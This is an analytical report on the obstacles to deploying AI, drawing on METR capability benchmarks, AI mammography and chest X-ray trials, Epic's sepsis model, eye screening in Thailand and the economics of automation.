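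The longer horizons are also uncertain. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is wide because the agent could already do most of the tasks. Of the 228 tasks in METR's current set, 31 take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31 (METR, 2026). In May it added a warning to its page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that this was still the page's last logged update in early October, by which time companies had released stronger models. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of public models as increasingly hard to measure.

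Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. A modest improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon tenfold, from 3 minutes to 30, but another tenfold increase, to 5 hours, takes a much larger improvement.

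Companies have recently begun to publish comparable figures for their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's coding agents perform on internal research tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the agents completed 46 percent of tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex programming tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Because these rates differ so much, an average across both kinds of work would be a poor predictor of how the agents perform on either.

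For 80 percent success, the usable tasks are again far shorter. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's and Google's internal data with METR's benchmark. The ratios Naam gives imply that models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the same models, the benchmark would suggest tasks 33 and 41 times as long, or more than six hours.

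Part of this gap is probably real. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR finds that agents do worse on messier work. But Naam had to estimate the benchmark figures by converting scores from another index. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. This could matter a great deal at the 80 percent success level, because if a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could complete more than 80 percent of them, however short the rest were. The internal figures are a better guide than the benchmark to what a researcher at these companies could safely leave to an agent, but a worse guide to how capable the agent is.

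METR's data also allow a rough estimate of how long extra reliability takes. Cotra reports that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year between 2019 and 2025. Opus 4.6's 50 and 80 percent horizons are nearly four doublings apart, so at that pace, agents would take about two years to go from 50 to 80 percent success on tasks of a given length. If the curve kept its shape above 90 percent, each further nine of reliability would take about six doublings, or a little over three years.

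Karpathy's experience at Tesla would suggest that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time. Here, however, that pattern follows from the type of curve METR fitted, and METR has too few tasks to check it at such high success rates. Progress may also have sped up, since Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after a model with a time horizon of about five hours.

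## Why has AI that reads scans not replaced radiologists?

A program that reads medical scans avoids many of the difficulties that delayed robots and self-driving cars, because a scan is already a digital file, it doesn't react to the program, and a doctor can check the answer before anyone acts on it. By March 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,524 devices that use AI, 76 percent of them for radiology, according to *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026). Yet *AI isn't replacing radiologists* (Mousa) reports that in 2025 American hospitals and clinics had more trouble than ever filling jobs for radiologists.

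### CheXNet's test

In 2017 a program called CheXNet seemed to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays better than radiologists do. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (*CheXNet*, 2017) trained it at Stanford on nearly 99,000 X-rays to estimate the probability of pneumonia from a new X-ray. They labeled the training X-rays with software that searched the original radiologists' reports for the names of diseases.

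Four Stanford radiologists then labelled 420 other X-rays from the same collection. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave CheXNet and each radiologist an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of pneumonia diagnoses that are correct with the share of pneumonia cases found. CheXNet scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387, though one scored 0.442.

All these scores are low because the test had no independent record of which patients had pneumonia. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored CheXNet and each radiologist against every other reader's labels and averaged the results. The scores therefore measure agreement, and the radiologists often disagreed, as MYCIN's judges had. CheXNet agreed with the other readers slightly more than the average radiologist did. This is good evidence that it had learned to read X-rays as radiologists do, but weak evidence that it was better than them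 at finding pneumonia.

The radiologists also had less information than they would have at work. They saw only a front view, although up to 15 percent of accurate diagnoses need a side view, and they knew nothing about the patients. A radiologist who knows that a patient has a fever and a cough can be more confident that a shadow on the lung is pneumonia, but CheXNet could not use that information.

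Later tests usually report two measures. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with a disease whom the reader correctly identifies, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the reader correctly clears. A program gives each scan a score, so its users can raise sensitivity by lowering the score that triggers an alarm, but this reduces specificity. Even a small reduction matters in screening, because nearly everyone screened is healthy. If 6 of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, losing one percentage point of specificity sends about ten more healthy women for further tests.

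CheXNet was also designed to detect only one disease, although its developers made another version for 14. According to Mousa, most commercial programs still detect only one finding in one type of image, such as lung nodules in a CT scan, a three-dimensional X-ray. About 60 percent of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which together account for a minority of American scans. A radiologist would have to run dozens of programs to cover a normal day's work, and would still have to look for everything the programs weren't designed to detect.

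Companies have started to combine several findings in one product. Blake reports that a product from Aidoc checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions. Aidoc reports an average specificity of 98 percent for the 11 newest. If the false alarms were independent, about a fifth of scans showing none of those 11 conditions would set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 0.20). A radiologist can dismiss most of these false alarms quickly, but without a radiologist each one might lead to another test.

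### Computer-aided detection in the clinic

Long before CheXNet, American radiologists used simpler software to read mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast. The FDA approved this software, called *computer-aided detection*, in 1998. It marked suspicious spots, and the radiologist decided whether they mattered.

Early tests of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms were encouraging. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read mammograms that included 31 cancers missed at an earlier screening. They spotted cancer in 42.1 percent of readings with the software and 32.2 percent without it, but they also recalled more healthy women (23.9 percent, compared with 16.9 percent). *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* describes a study by Freer and Ulissey in which radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and eight more after seeing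 the software's marks, a gain of 19.5 percent.

In 2001 Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, began paying radiologists about $7 more for each screening mammogram they read with the software. By 2008 they were using it for 74 percent of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied the software in ordinary practice, using about 430,000 mammograms from more than 200,000 women at 43 clinics in Colorado, New Hampshire and Washington between 1998 and 2002. Seven of the clinics adopted the software during that time. Their doctors then did 20 percent more biopsies but did not find significantly more cancer. Specificity fell from 90.2 to 87.2 percent, which meant about 30 more false alarms for every 1,000 women without cancer.

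These clinics were new to the software, so their radiologists might have improved with practice. Lehman and colleagues (2015) studied 323,973 women over a later period, from 2003 to 2009. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* reports that they found a sensitivity of 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without it, and a specificity of 91.6 percent with it and 91.4 percent without it. Neither study assigned women at random, but both were large, and neither found the benefit that the early tests had led people to expect.

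The design of the early studies probably explains some of the difference. Freer and Ulissey credited the software with every cancer that radiologists found only after seeing its marks. But radiologists who know the marks are coming may look less carefully the first time, so they might have found some of those eight cancers without the software. Radiologists in that study also rejected 97.4 percent of the marks, which made the marks easy to ignore.

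Mousa cites a review of 27 studies in which the software did not raise the number of cancers found but increased recalls by 10 percent. Using a second human reader for each mammogram, instead of the software, raised the number of cancers found and slightly reduced recalls.

By 2012, use had spread further, to 83 percent of digital screening mammograms, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings*. Medicare made the extra payment until 2018, so radiologists had a financial reason to run the software whether or not it helped. Its popularity was therefore poor evidence that it worked.

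### When doctors follow the machine

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output, or its lack of output, even when the machine is wrong. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, 20 breast-screening specialists using the software found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms. A different group working without it found 68 percent of the cancers in the same mammograms. The gap was widest for cancers the software had failed to mark, which suggests that many readers assumed unmarked images were healthy.

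More recent experiments found similar effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews one in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions they said came from a new AI system. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 12 of the last 40 wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were 79.7 and 19.8 percent.

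In another experiment, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) looked at 60 mammograms with and without AI. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71 percent without its help and 39 percent with it.

The AI was wrong far more often in these experiments than it would be in a hospital, and the readers knew that their mistakes would not harm patients. The results are good evidence that wrong advice misleads even experts, but hospitals can't use them to estimate how many patients it would harm. Doctors who are badly misled in a few cases may still do better overall if the AI helps them in many others.

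Developers can reduce the problem by hiding the AI's findings until the radiologist has formed an opinion. But this precaution is not enough by itself, because the FDA already required radiologists to read each digital mammogram before looking at the older software's marks.

### Accuracy at another hospital

Programs that read scans can lose accuracy because of *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it processes in use. This can happen even when the doctors are equally good, unlike with the Leeds program, which lost accuracy when less experienced doctors examined the patients.

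Zech and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks like CheXNet to find pneumonia on X-rays from some American hospitals and tested them on X-rays from others. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from outside hospitals. The networks had also learned to recognise almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34 percent of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent from another, so a network could raise its score just by recognising the hospital. That shortcut doesn't help at a new hospital, and testing on more X-rays from the original hospitals would not reveal the problem.

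Many products have never been tested in a way that could detect this. Mousa reports that among models with a disclosed number of test sites in 2024, 38 percent were tested on data from a single hospital. Training datasets also tend to leave out blurred, dark or ambiguous images. One radiologist told Mousa about a program that mistook surgical staples for bleeding because both look bright on the scan.

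Even a well-tested program may need adjusting when it is put into use. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested Google's mammogram-reading AI on past scans of 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. It found 54.1 percent of the cancers that appeared within 39 months, while the first human reader found 43.7 percent. The AI's specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3 percent compared with 95.2 percent.

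Kelly and colleagues then ran the program on new patients at two London services without letting it affect their care. It would have recalled 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, compared with 3.8 and 5.3 percent for the first human readers. The program still ranked mammograms by risk as well as before, but the researchers had set its recall threshold using scans from 2016, seven years before the 2023 trial. After they raised the threshold, the program's recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent.

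A high recall rate is easy to notice, and this one took about two weeks to spot. It would be harder to notice if a program started missing cancers. The London trial included only 73 cancers among 9,266 women, so the number found in any one week could vary widely by chance.

### Better results in Sweden and Germany

Modern AI has done much better in breast screening than the software of the 1990s. The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In one group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, AI assigned each mammogram to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious areas.

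In a trial of mammography screening, radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44 percent fewer readings to do. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results on *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the results make it unlikely that the lighter workload caused many more missed cancers.

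In the final results, sensitivity also rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, while specificity stayed at 98.5 percent. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers. With AI, screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. The other 1.2 cancers would otherwise have appeared later or never caused any harm. Finding a cancer early may save a life, but finding a harmless one leads to unnecessary treatment. MASAI did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis, so it is not yet clear how much of the higher sensitivity benefits patients.

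A German study, PRAIM, was larger but less controlled. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 460,000 women at 12 sites that used software from the Berlin company Vara, which funded the study. The software labelled clearly normal mammograms "normal", and its "safety net" warned radiologists if they had cleared a mammogram that the AI rated highly suspicious.

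Radiologists using the software found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not recall more women. But radiologists chose when to use it, and some did so mainly for mammograms it had already labelled normal. Both rates are statistically corrected for this habit, and the uncorrected rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0. The correction is reasonable, and the result held under several other methods, but a randomised trial would not have needed it. About 60% of the additional cancers were an early form that may never spread.

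In both studies, a radiologist could still look at every mammogram. The studies show that AI can do much of a second reader's work, which is valuable in Europe. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader's work for AI to take over.

### Scans that no radiologist reads

Eisemann and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the mammograms that the software labelled normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7 percent less reading to do, but the screening would have missed the 20 cancers they found among the 154,891 "normal" mammograms in the AI group, about one in 7,700. But the safety net had led to 204 cancer diagnoses, so the estimated detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI.

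In September 2026 Vara received European certification for a product that works this way. In its announcement, Vara described the product as the first certified AI to report a screening mammogram as normal without a radiologist reading it. The certification covers only organised screening, and at least one radiologist must still read every mammogram that the AI does not consider clearly normal. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that the company's main study, PRAIM, tested a different mode. Its evidence for leaving mammograms unread is therefore only a calculation based on what happened when radiologists were reading them.

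The certification depended partly on a second system that monitors the AI. This system tracks recalls, detected cancers and equipment changes at each site, and returns the site to full human reading if they move outside set limits. It should quickly catch a problem like the one in London. A rise in missed cancers would take longer to detect because, if nobody reads the mammograms the AI classifies as normal, they appear only when women develop symptoms or return for their next screening.

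MedTech Dive reports that more than half of Germany's screening programme runs on Vara's software. Screening centres would therefore have little new equipment to install. But Germany's binding national guideline requires two radiologists to read each mammogram, and the NHS also requires two human readers. Vara doesn't expect the new mode to be used immediately, but hopes the certification will lead to trials and new guidelines.

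The FDA divides imaging software into *assistive* products, whose results a doctor must review, and *autonomous* ones, which work without a doctor. The maker of an assistive product only has to show that it performs as well as a product already on the market. An autonomous product must also reliably reject scans it cannot read, since a fault could harm thousands of people before anyone noticed. IDx-DR, one of the few to pass, looks for eye damage caused by diabetes. It accepts only adults who have not already been diagnosed with such damage, and it rejects photographs with glare or poor focus. Mousa adds that makers need new approval after retraining a model, which delays improvements.

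A hospital also needs insurance. Mousa found that American malpractice policies now often cover only interpretations that a licensed physician has "reviewed and authenticated", and that the insurer Berkley has an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers worry that one faulty program could injure many patients at once. The maker of IDx-DR solved the insurance problem by promising to pay for harm caused by the program's errors if the clinic follows the approved instructions. Other companies could make the same promise if they trusted their products enough.

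Even with permission, hospitals might hesitate to leave mammograms unread, as a rough calculation shows. German radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on a mammogram labelled normal. At American radiologists' average income of $520,000 a year, and assuming 2,000 hours of work, that costs just under $3. If a hospital misses one more cancer for every 7,700 of these mammograms it leaves unread, it saves about $22,000 per missed cancer. A single malpractice payment could easily cost more than that, although most missed cancers would not lead to one. This calculation leaves out the cancers that the AI finds and radiologists miss, but patients rarely sue over a cancer that the hospital has found.

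Even when a doctor stays in charge, it is unclear who is responsible for mistakes. Sánchez explains that a doctor might be liable for following wrong advice from an AI system or for rejecting correct advice. The body that handles negligence claims against the NHS has received its first claims in which AI may have played a part.

### How much time would instant reading save?

Besides reading scans, radiologists supervise examinations, decide how staff should perform them, discuss results with other doctors and teach. Mousa cites a 2012 study that followed staff radiologists at three hospitals and found they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images.

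Radiologists spend only part of their time interpreting scans, which limits how much faster reading can raise their output. If interpretation takes a share a of a radiologist's time and AI removes a fraction r of that work, the radiologist can handle 1/(1 − ar) times as many scans, assuming other tasks take the same time per scan as before. With a = 0.36 and instant reading (r = 1), output rises to 1/0.64 ≈ 1.56 times its old level. If AI saved 44 percent of reading time, in line with the reduction in readings in MASAI, output would rise by only 19 percent.

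A reader of Mousa's essay objected that many radiologists now work entirely from home, reading scans and rarely speaking to patients or other doctors. The study predates this change, so 36 percent is probably too low for the profession as a whole. The result depends heavily on the true share, as the table shows with two higher example values.

| Share of time spent interpreting | Output if reading were instant | Output if reading took 44% less time |
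|---|---|---|
| 36% | 1.56 times | 1.19 times |
| 60% | 2.5 times | 1.36 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.66 times |

AI that can read scans without a radiologist therefore threatens remote radiologists much more than those on hospital staff. If AI only makes radiologists faster, the two groups face fairly similar risks. AI is also beginning to help with other parts of the job. According to Knowable Magazine, some products draft the written report. A radiologist still has to check the draft, so the time saved depends on how often it is right.

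### More scans, more radiologists

When each radiologist can read more scans, hospitals need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grows more slowly than each radiologist's output. Radiologists became much faster when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General Hospital, their productivity rose within a year by 27 percent for ordinary X-rays and 98 percent for CT scans. In one set of figures, the typical wait for X-ray results fell from 76 hours to 38 for patients sent home from emergency departments.

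Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs as a result. Doctors ordered more scans, partly because the results came quickly enough to be useful. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60 percent. Growth of that size would have offset the whole 56 percent gain from instant reading in the hospital example. But scanners also became faster and better during those years, so quicker reading caused only part of the increase. Demand may not rise as much if reading gets faster again.

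So far the labour market shows no sign that AI is replacing radiologists. In 2025, nine years after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, American programmes offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, 4 percent more than the year before. Radiologists' average income was 48 percent higher than in 2015, or about 9 percent higher after inflation. Knowable Magazine cites a projection that the number of radiologists will grow by at least 26 percent over the next three decades, which is less than 1 percent a year.

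Radiologists' pay and vacancies are poor evidence about what AI could do, because hospitals have not used it intensively. By one estimate, about 48 percent of American radiologists used any AI in 2024. In a 2025 survey of organisations that had started to pilot or deploy AI in radiology, only 19 percent reported a high degree of success. Pay and vacancies would also probably look much the same if the programs were excellent but the law required a radiologist to check every result.

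Some hospital leaders think the law is now the main obstacle. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." Seth quotes this remark in *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk -- it moves it to patients* and disagrees, arguing that AI cannot yet combine a scan with a patient's history or take responsibility for an error. Both have something to gain, because Katz's hospitals would save on salaries and Seth, a radiologist, works for Rad AI, which sells software to radiologists.

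The German calculation makes Katz's claim plausible for screening mammograms. More than half of them might need no radiologist, and the AI could find enough other cancers to make up for those it missed. But screening mammograms are a narrow and unusually repetitive part of radiology, and about 97 percent of them are normal. Researchers have also tested AI on them in hundreds of thousands of women. No comparable trials support leaving most other kinds of scan unread by a radiologist.

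## Which obstacles recur, and which would better AI remove?

Expert systems, Baxter, self-driving cars and AI for radiology had very different fates, but the people trying to use them often ran into the same obstacles. The table rates the evidence that each obstacle delayed or limited use. "Strong" means a measurement, direct comparison or explicit rule shows the effect. "Moderate" means several observers describe it or a measurement points to it indirectly. "Weak" means the evidence is one account or an inference, and a dash means there is little sign of the effect.

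| Obstacle | Type | Expert systems | Baxter | Self-driving cars | AI for radiology | Would better AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Technical | Weak | Moderate | Strong | Strong for older software, weaker now | Yes |
| Distribution shift | Technical | Moderate | – | Moderate | Strong | Mostly |
| Speed or precision | Technical | Moderate | Strong | – | – | Sometimes only with new hardware |
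| Fit with work | External | Strong | Moderate | – | Moderate | Partly |
| Maintenance | Both | Strong | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Partly |
| Unit cost | External | Moderate | – | Moderate | Weak | Partly |
| Liability and regulation | External | Weak | – | Moderate | Strong | Only indirectly |
| Partial coverage of the job | Technical | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Mostly |

Reliability is rated a weak obstacle for expert systems because MYCIN matched the specialists and XCON got at least 95 percent of its orders right. Regulation is rated only a moderate obstacle for cars because Waymo waited more than two years after Arizona had allowed driverless vehicles. Cost has a dash for Baxter because Baxter was cheaper than the robots that outsold it.

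No obstacle has strong evidence in all four cases. The obstacles depended largely on whether the machine worked alone or advised someone. A driverless taxi has nobody on board to catch its mistakes, so it needed very high reliability. MYCIN and the mammogram software advised doctors, who could reject bad advice but had to find time for it. Removing the person raises the reliability a system needs, but it also avoids much of the trouble of fitting the system into that person's workday.

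Most of these obstacles appeared together, so their effects are hard to separate. Studies of a hospital warning system, an eye-screening program and the cost of computer vision each come closer to isolating a single obstacle.

### Epic's late warnings

Epic's sepsis model recalculated each patient's risk every 15 to 20 minutes from the hospital's electronic records. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of those stays, and the model missed 1,709 of these cases, or 67 percent.

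It also raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom 843 had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. Doctors had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of those 843, so only about one alerted patient in 38 had sepsis that a doctor still needed to notice.

Such a model is usually measured by its *area under the curve*, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random patient with the disease than to a random patient without it. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan researchers found 0.63. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic used billing records to decide who had it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research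 suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, agreed that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but thought its definition was of little use to a hospital.

One of the sepsis model's clues, a prescription for antibiotics, was available in real use, but too late to help. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) showed this by scoring the model at different times in 77,582 hospital stays. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote instead that the clue would not be available at all.

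| Scores the researchers counted | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| All scores until the patient left hospital | 0.87 |
| Only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only scores from before that point and before any sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 |

Those signs were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. Without them the model did no better than guessing, so a large part of its apparent accuracy came from what doctors had already noticed. The 0.47 may slightly understate the model's accuracy, because the model had less data early in a stay, and patients who never developed sepsis often had more time to reach a high score.

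Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and it did much better on a similar test. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covered 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only risk scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis.

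Each health system had first retrained the new version on its own past patients, so some of the improvement may come from local data. Local differences clearly mattered, since one health system had to set the alarm at a score of 14 to catch 60 percent of cases and another had to set it at 37. The original version's performance had also varied between hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that it did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once.

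Even the second version raises 21 to 35 alerts for each case it catches that will develop within 12 hours, and someone has to deal with the false alarms.

### Eye screening in Thailand

Google's program for detecting diabetic eye disease had a different problem, since it was accurate and clearly needed. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists. Nurses sent away photographs of patients' eyes and could wait ten weeks for results, which the program could give in under ten minutes.

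Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses in 11 Thai clinics that were trying Google's system. The program rejected pictures that were too poor to judge safely, and the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Those patients had to see a specialist on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The program ran on remote computers, and several clinics had slow internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since six in the morning and the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

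A trial in the same national screening programme confirms that accuracy was not the difficulty. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine sites. The program detected 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for the specialists who checked its work, and raised about as many false alarms as they did.

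Better AI could have solved part of the problem by coping with darker or blurrier pictures, but slow internet would have remained an obstacle unless the AI could also run on a computer in the clinic. The researchers found a simpler remedy for the rejected pictures, which changed the workflow but not the program. Beede's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020) reports that they asked eye specialists to review those pictures alongside the patient's records before asking anyone to travel.

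The clinics delayed the system but did not stop it. By 2025, Google's program had screened more than 600,000 patients in India. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) checked a random sample of 4,537 and found that the system had detected 97 percent of severe cases.

### What would a bakery save?

A system can be accurate and convenient and still cost more than the work it replaces. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, use the example of a bakery whose five bakers each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking the quality of ingredients. A camera and a trained program might do this, but would save only about $14,000 a year, far less than they would cost to build and maintain.

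Svanberg and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 414 tasks in American businesses that involve looking at something. They asked people who knew each task how accurate an automated system would have to be. They estimated the cost of building a system that accurate and running it for five years, including engineers, training data, computing and regular retraining. At the costs of the time, firms would have found it worthwhile to automate tasks that accounted for only 23 percent of the wages paid for this work.

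Scale matters so much because most of the cost comes before the system does any work. If the bakery's system cost $100,000 a year, seven bakeries of that size would have to share it to break even. Svanberg and colleagues call this break-even size the *minimum viable scale* and find that selling one system to many firms would make far more tasks worth automating.

The cost of data in the model also rises as a power law, so each additional nine of reliability multiplies it by the same factor. This is much less favourable than Karpathy's rule that each nine takes the same amount of work, although he was describing a whole engineering programme and the model describes training on more examples.

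A firm can avoid the most expensive part of automating a task by automating only some of it. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) allow for this in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a later study by several of the same researchers. They estimate that individual firms would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for about 11 percent of the labour cost of vision tasks, mostly by having AI do part of a task while a person does the rest. The studies use different models, so the lower figure does not mean that automation became less attractive after 2024. Li and colleagues also find that the share rises sharply if the whole economy can use the same system.

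Both percentages estimate what firms ought to do, and neither study observed what they did. The estimates also assume that someone pays to build or adapt a system for each task. A program that could check ingredients after a few minutes' instruction would avoid most of that expense.

### Outside limits or missing ability?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, mainly because of limits outside the model. In high-stakes work, they argue, safety concerns slow both adoption and the experiments that would improve a system. In other work, much of what employees know is not written down, so AI has to learn it separately in each industry or even each firm. Privacy rules can stop one firm's experience from helping another.

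Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that blaming limited deployment on slow diffusion is "cope for missing capabilities". Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who points out that skilled immigrants join a new economy quickly and that AI with human abilities could do the same. Patel thinks such an AI would be even easier to bring in than a new employee, because it could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that liked one copy could order more without risking a bad hire. Companies would then spend trillions of dollars a year on it. Since they were spending a tiny fraction of that, Patel concludes that the models could not yet do the work.

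Patel gives the example of a biologist who had to decide whether dots on a slide were macrophages, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that each laboratory prepares its slides differently and that everyone's job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which a person learns without a separate training project for each. This is the same problem the bakery faced, but Patel traces the high cost to the system's inability to learn on the job.

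One way to test Patel's view is to ask whether a skilled person would have met the same obstacle. On a hospital ward, a human consultant with MYCIN's knowledge would have talked to the patient and read the laboratory results without anyone typing them in. A new employee at Mary Kay could have learned the new packaging rules from colleagues. These were problems of fit and maintenance, but a more capable system would have largely avoided them. Patel's view is also consistent with Baxter's lack of precision and Waymo's long wait in Arizona.

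Patel's argument does not fit Germany's rule that two radiologists must read each mammogram, since even a perfect program is not a radiologist. Byrnes's comparison is weak here too, because a foreign doctor usually needs a licence, and often more training, before treating patients. Epic's customers also fit Patel's argument poorly. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, although Epic had been offering a much better second version for three years.

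Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's sepsis model within about three years, before independent researchers showed how poorly it worked. That also makes it an awkward example for Narayanan and Kapoor, who cite it as evidence that AI spreads slowly where safety matters. The older mammogram software likewise spread widely without much evidence of benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor have better evidence. They reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. Safety is one likely reason for keeping the older methods, although users may also have found that newer ones predicted little better.

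Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Patel partly over how to classify the same fact. They count unwritten knowledge as a limit outside the model, while Patel counts the model's inability to pick it up as a missing capability. They also disagree about what would happen if AI could learn on the job as well as a person does. Patel expects firms to adopt such AI very quickly, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to need years to adapt, as factories did with electricity. None of the four cases involved such a system, so they cannot settle which prediction is right.

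For the narrower systems that did exist, the evidence favours Patel's explanation, missing capability, before there was a good product, and Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation afterwards. Baxter and the early self-driving cars mostly lacked the ability to do the job. Once Vara had software that could clear normal mammograms, guidelines became a larger part of the delay. Patel's use of revenue cannot detect this change, because spending could be low under either explanation.

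### What failure stories leave out

All four cases are well known partly because they disappointed people or took a long time. Technologies that went smoothly from demonstration to use attract fewer investigations, so it is easy to mistake a common difficulty for a cause of failure. Suppose that 50 technologies succeed and 50 fail, and that 40 in each group fit badly with people's work at first. Someone who studies only the failures will find the problem in 80 percent of them. But half of the technologies failed whether or not they had the problem, so it made no difference in this example.

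Heavy maintenance alone doesn't end a system's use. XCON, one of the successes, needed far more maintenance than the system Mary Kay abandoned, yet Digital kept paying for it.

People also tend to name causes after they know the outcome. Rethink's distributors blamed Baxter's springs after the company closed. If factories had bought the robot in large numbers, the same people might have praised the springs for making it safe. Evidence from before the outcome, such as Brooks's 2012 warning that Baxter was a poor choice for precise work, is more useful.

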